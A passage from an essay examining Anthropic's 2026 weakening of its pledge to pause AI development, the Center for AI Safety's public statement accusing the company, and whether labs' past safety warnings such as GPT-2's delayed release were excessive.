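| Strong evidence that some are close behind and less careful | Pause or delay | No promise to delay |
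| Not enough to tell | Pause or delay | Anthropic's best judgment |

Under the 2023 policy, doubt about safety was a reason to stop. The promise in the new policy applies only if Anthropic also has good evidence about its rivals, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough. Labs publish little about unreleased models, so the situation in the last row may be the most common.

Anthropic gave several reasons besides the ambiguous thresholds described earlier. It argued that if one careful company stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do research on the best models. Anthropic (2026) also argued that a single company might find it impossible to meet the strictest requirements, citing a report by the research organization RAND that described security against the most capable governments as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have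 defined the future requirements so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit.

Withdrawing a promise openly is better than quietly redefining it until it means nothing. But a promise to pause matters most when competitors are close behind, because that is when a lab has a lot to lose by pausing. Anthropic considered competition in 2023 and ruled it out as an excuse, so it can't easily present competition as a surprise. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

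Anthropic's defense is that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it changed the policy before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. If that is right, the company never broke the promise in practice. Its confidence that it could bind itself alone still proved misplaced. In September 2026, according to City AM, it was still telling reporters that its policy set out when to slow development. This was accurate, but readers who remembered the original promise would probably have read too much into it.

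There is direct evidence of commercial pressure here. Firstpost reported that Anthropic told Business Insider the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In *Anthropic's Last Brake Disconnects*, Savine quotes Dario Amodei describing "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" on a podcast 11 days before the change. Semafor reported that a board member defended the new policy as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

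None of this shows that investors asked for the change. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* observes that Anthropic was worth $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it dropped it, but does not claim that one caused the other. California's SB 53, which makes it illegal for a large lab to break its published framework, took effect less than two months before the change and may also have played a part. Anthropic did not give the law as a reason, and it describes its legal compliance in a separate document, so this connection is a guess.

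All these pressures pushed Anthropic toward a less definite promise. An audience that wanted certainty about safety would have preferred the 2023 version.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a public attack on the company, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

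*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers included the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and, according to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development. People with such different views can sign the same sentence for different reasons, so the number of signatures is better evidence of distrust than of any particular danger.

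The charge about pledges is partly right. Anthropic did weaken its promise to pause, but "quietly" is a poor description of the February change, which it announced and explained in a long post. The word fits some earlier revisions better. The charge about courting investors is plausible, since a reputation for safety can help sell shares, but the short text contains no evidence that Anthropic chose its words for that purpose.

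Like many of the labs' own claims, the conclusion can't be disproved, because it doesn't define "a safe AI company". The critics were also addressing investors just before a sale, when a firm accusation would get more attention than a careful one.

### When labs warn too much

The usual example of excessive alarm is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 but did not release in full. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* repeats the common account that OpenAI considered the model too dangerous to release. OpenAI was less definite at the time. It cited concerns about malicious uses, called its decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

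If OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 was a forecast that the model would do serious harm, the forecast was wrong. OpenAI's defenders reply that the delay was a precaution, not a forecast. If a lab delays every model that it thinks has a 10% chance of causing serious harm, and its estimates are well calibrated, nine out of ten delays will look unnecessary afterward. The policy is still sensible as long as a delay does less than a tenth as much damage as the harm it would prevent.

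This defense is sound, but a lab could use it to excuse any false alarm. It is most convincing when the lab has stated a probability in advance, because critics can then check whether about one in ten of the delayed models was dangerous. OpenAI gave no probability for GPT-2, and a single model would not have been enough to test one.

Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to strengthen its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons may be a more recent case. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a trial in which 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models did not significantly affect whether they completed a core set of tasks, so the precaution may have been unnecessary for those models. But a trial of that size could miss a modest effect, and Anthropic had claimed only that it could not rule out the danger, which was true.

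A precaution can also turn out to be early rather than excessive. In December 2025, OpenAI began planning as though each new model could pose a "high" risk in cybersecurity, though this was an assumption rather than a finding (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*). Nine months later, OpenAI's findings about Astra's hacking abilities confirmed the assumption.

Labs may have commercial reasons to sound alarmed, because calling a model dangerous also makes it sound impressive. A month after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI created a for-profit arm to raise money, and some critics dismissed its warning about the model as publicity. The timing is the only evidence for that motive. Warnings can also hurt a lab. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* describes how the company withheld its most powerful model and called for an industry slowdown, and how the White House then shut down its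 flagship models. The Next Web presents this as the government turning Anthropic's warnings against it. If other labs read the episode the same way, they have a reason to be quieter about the next danger they find.
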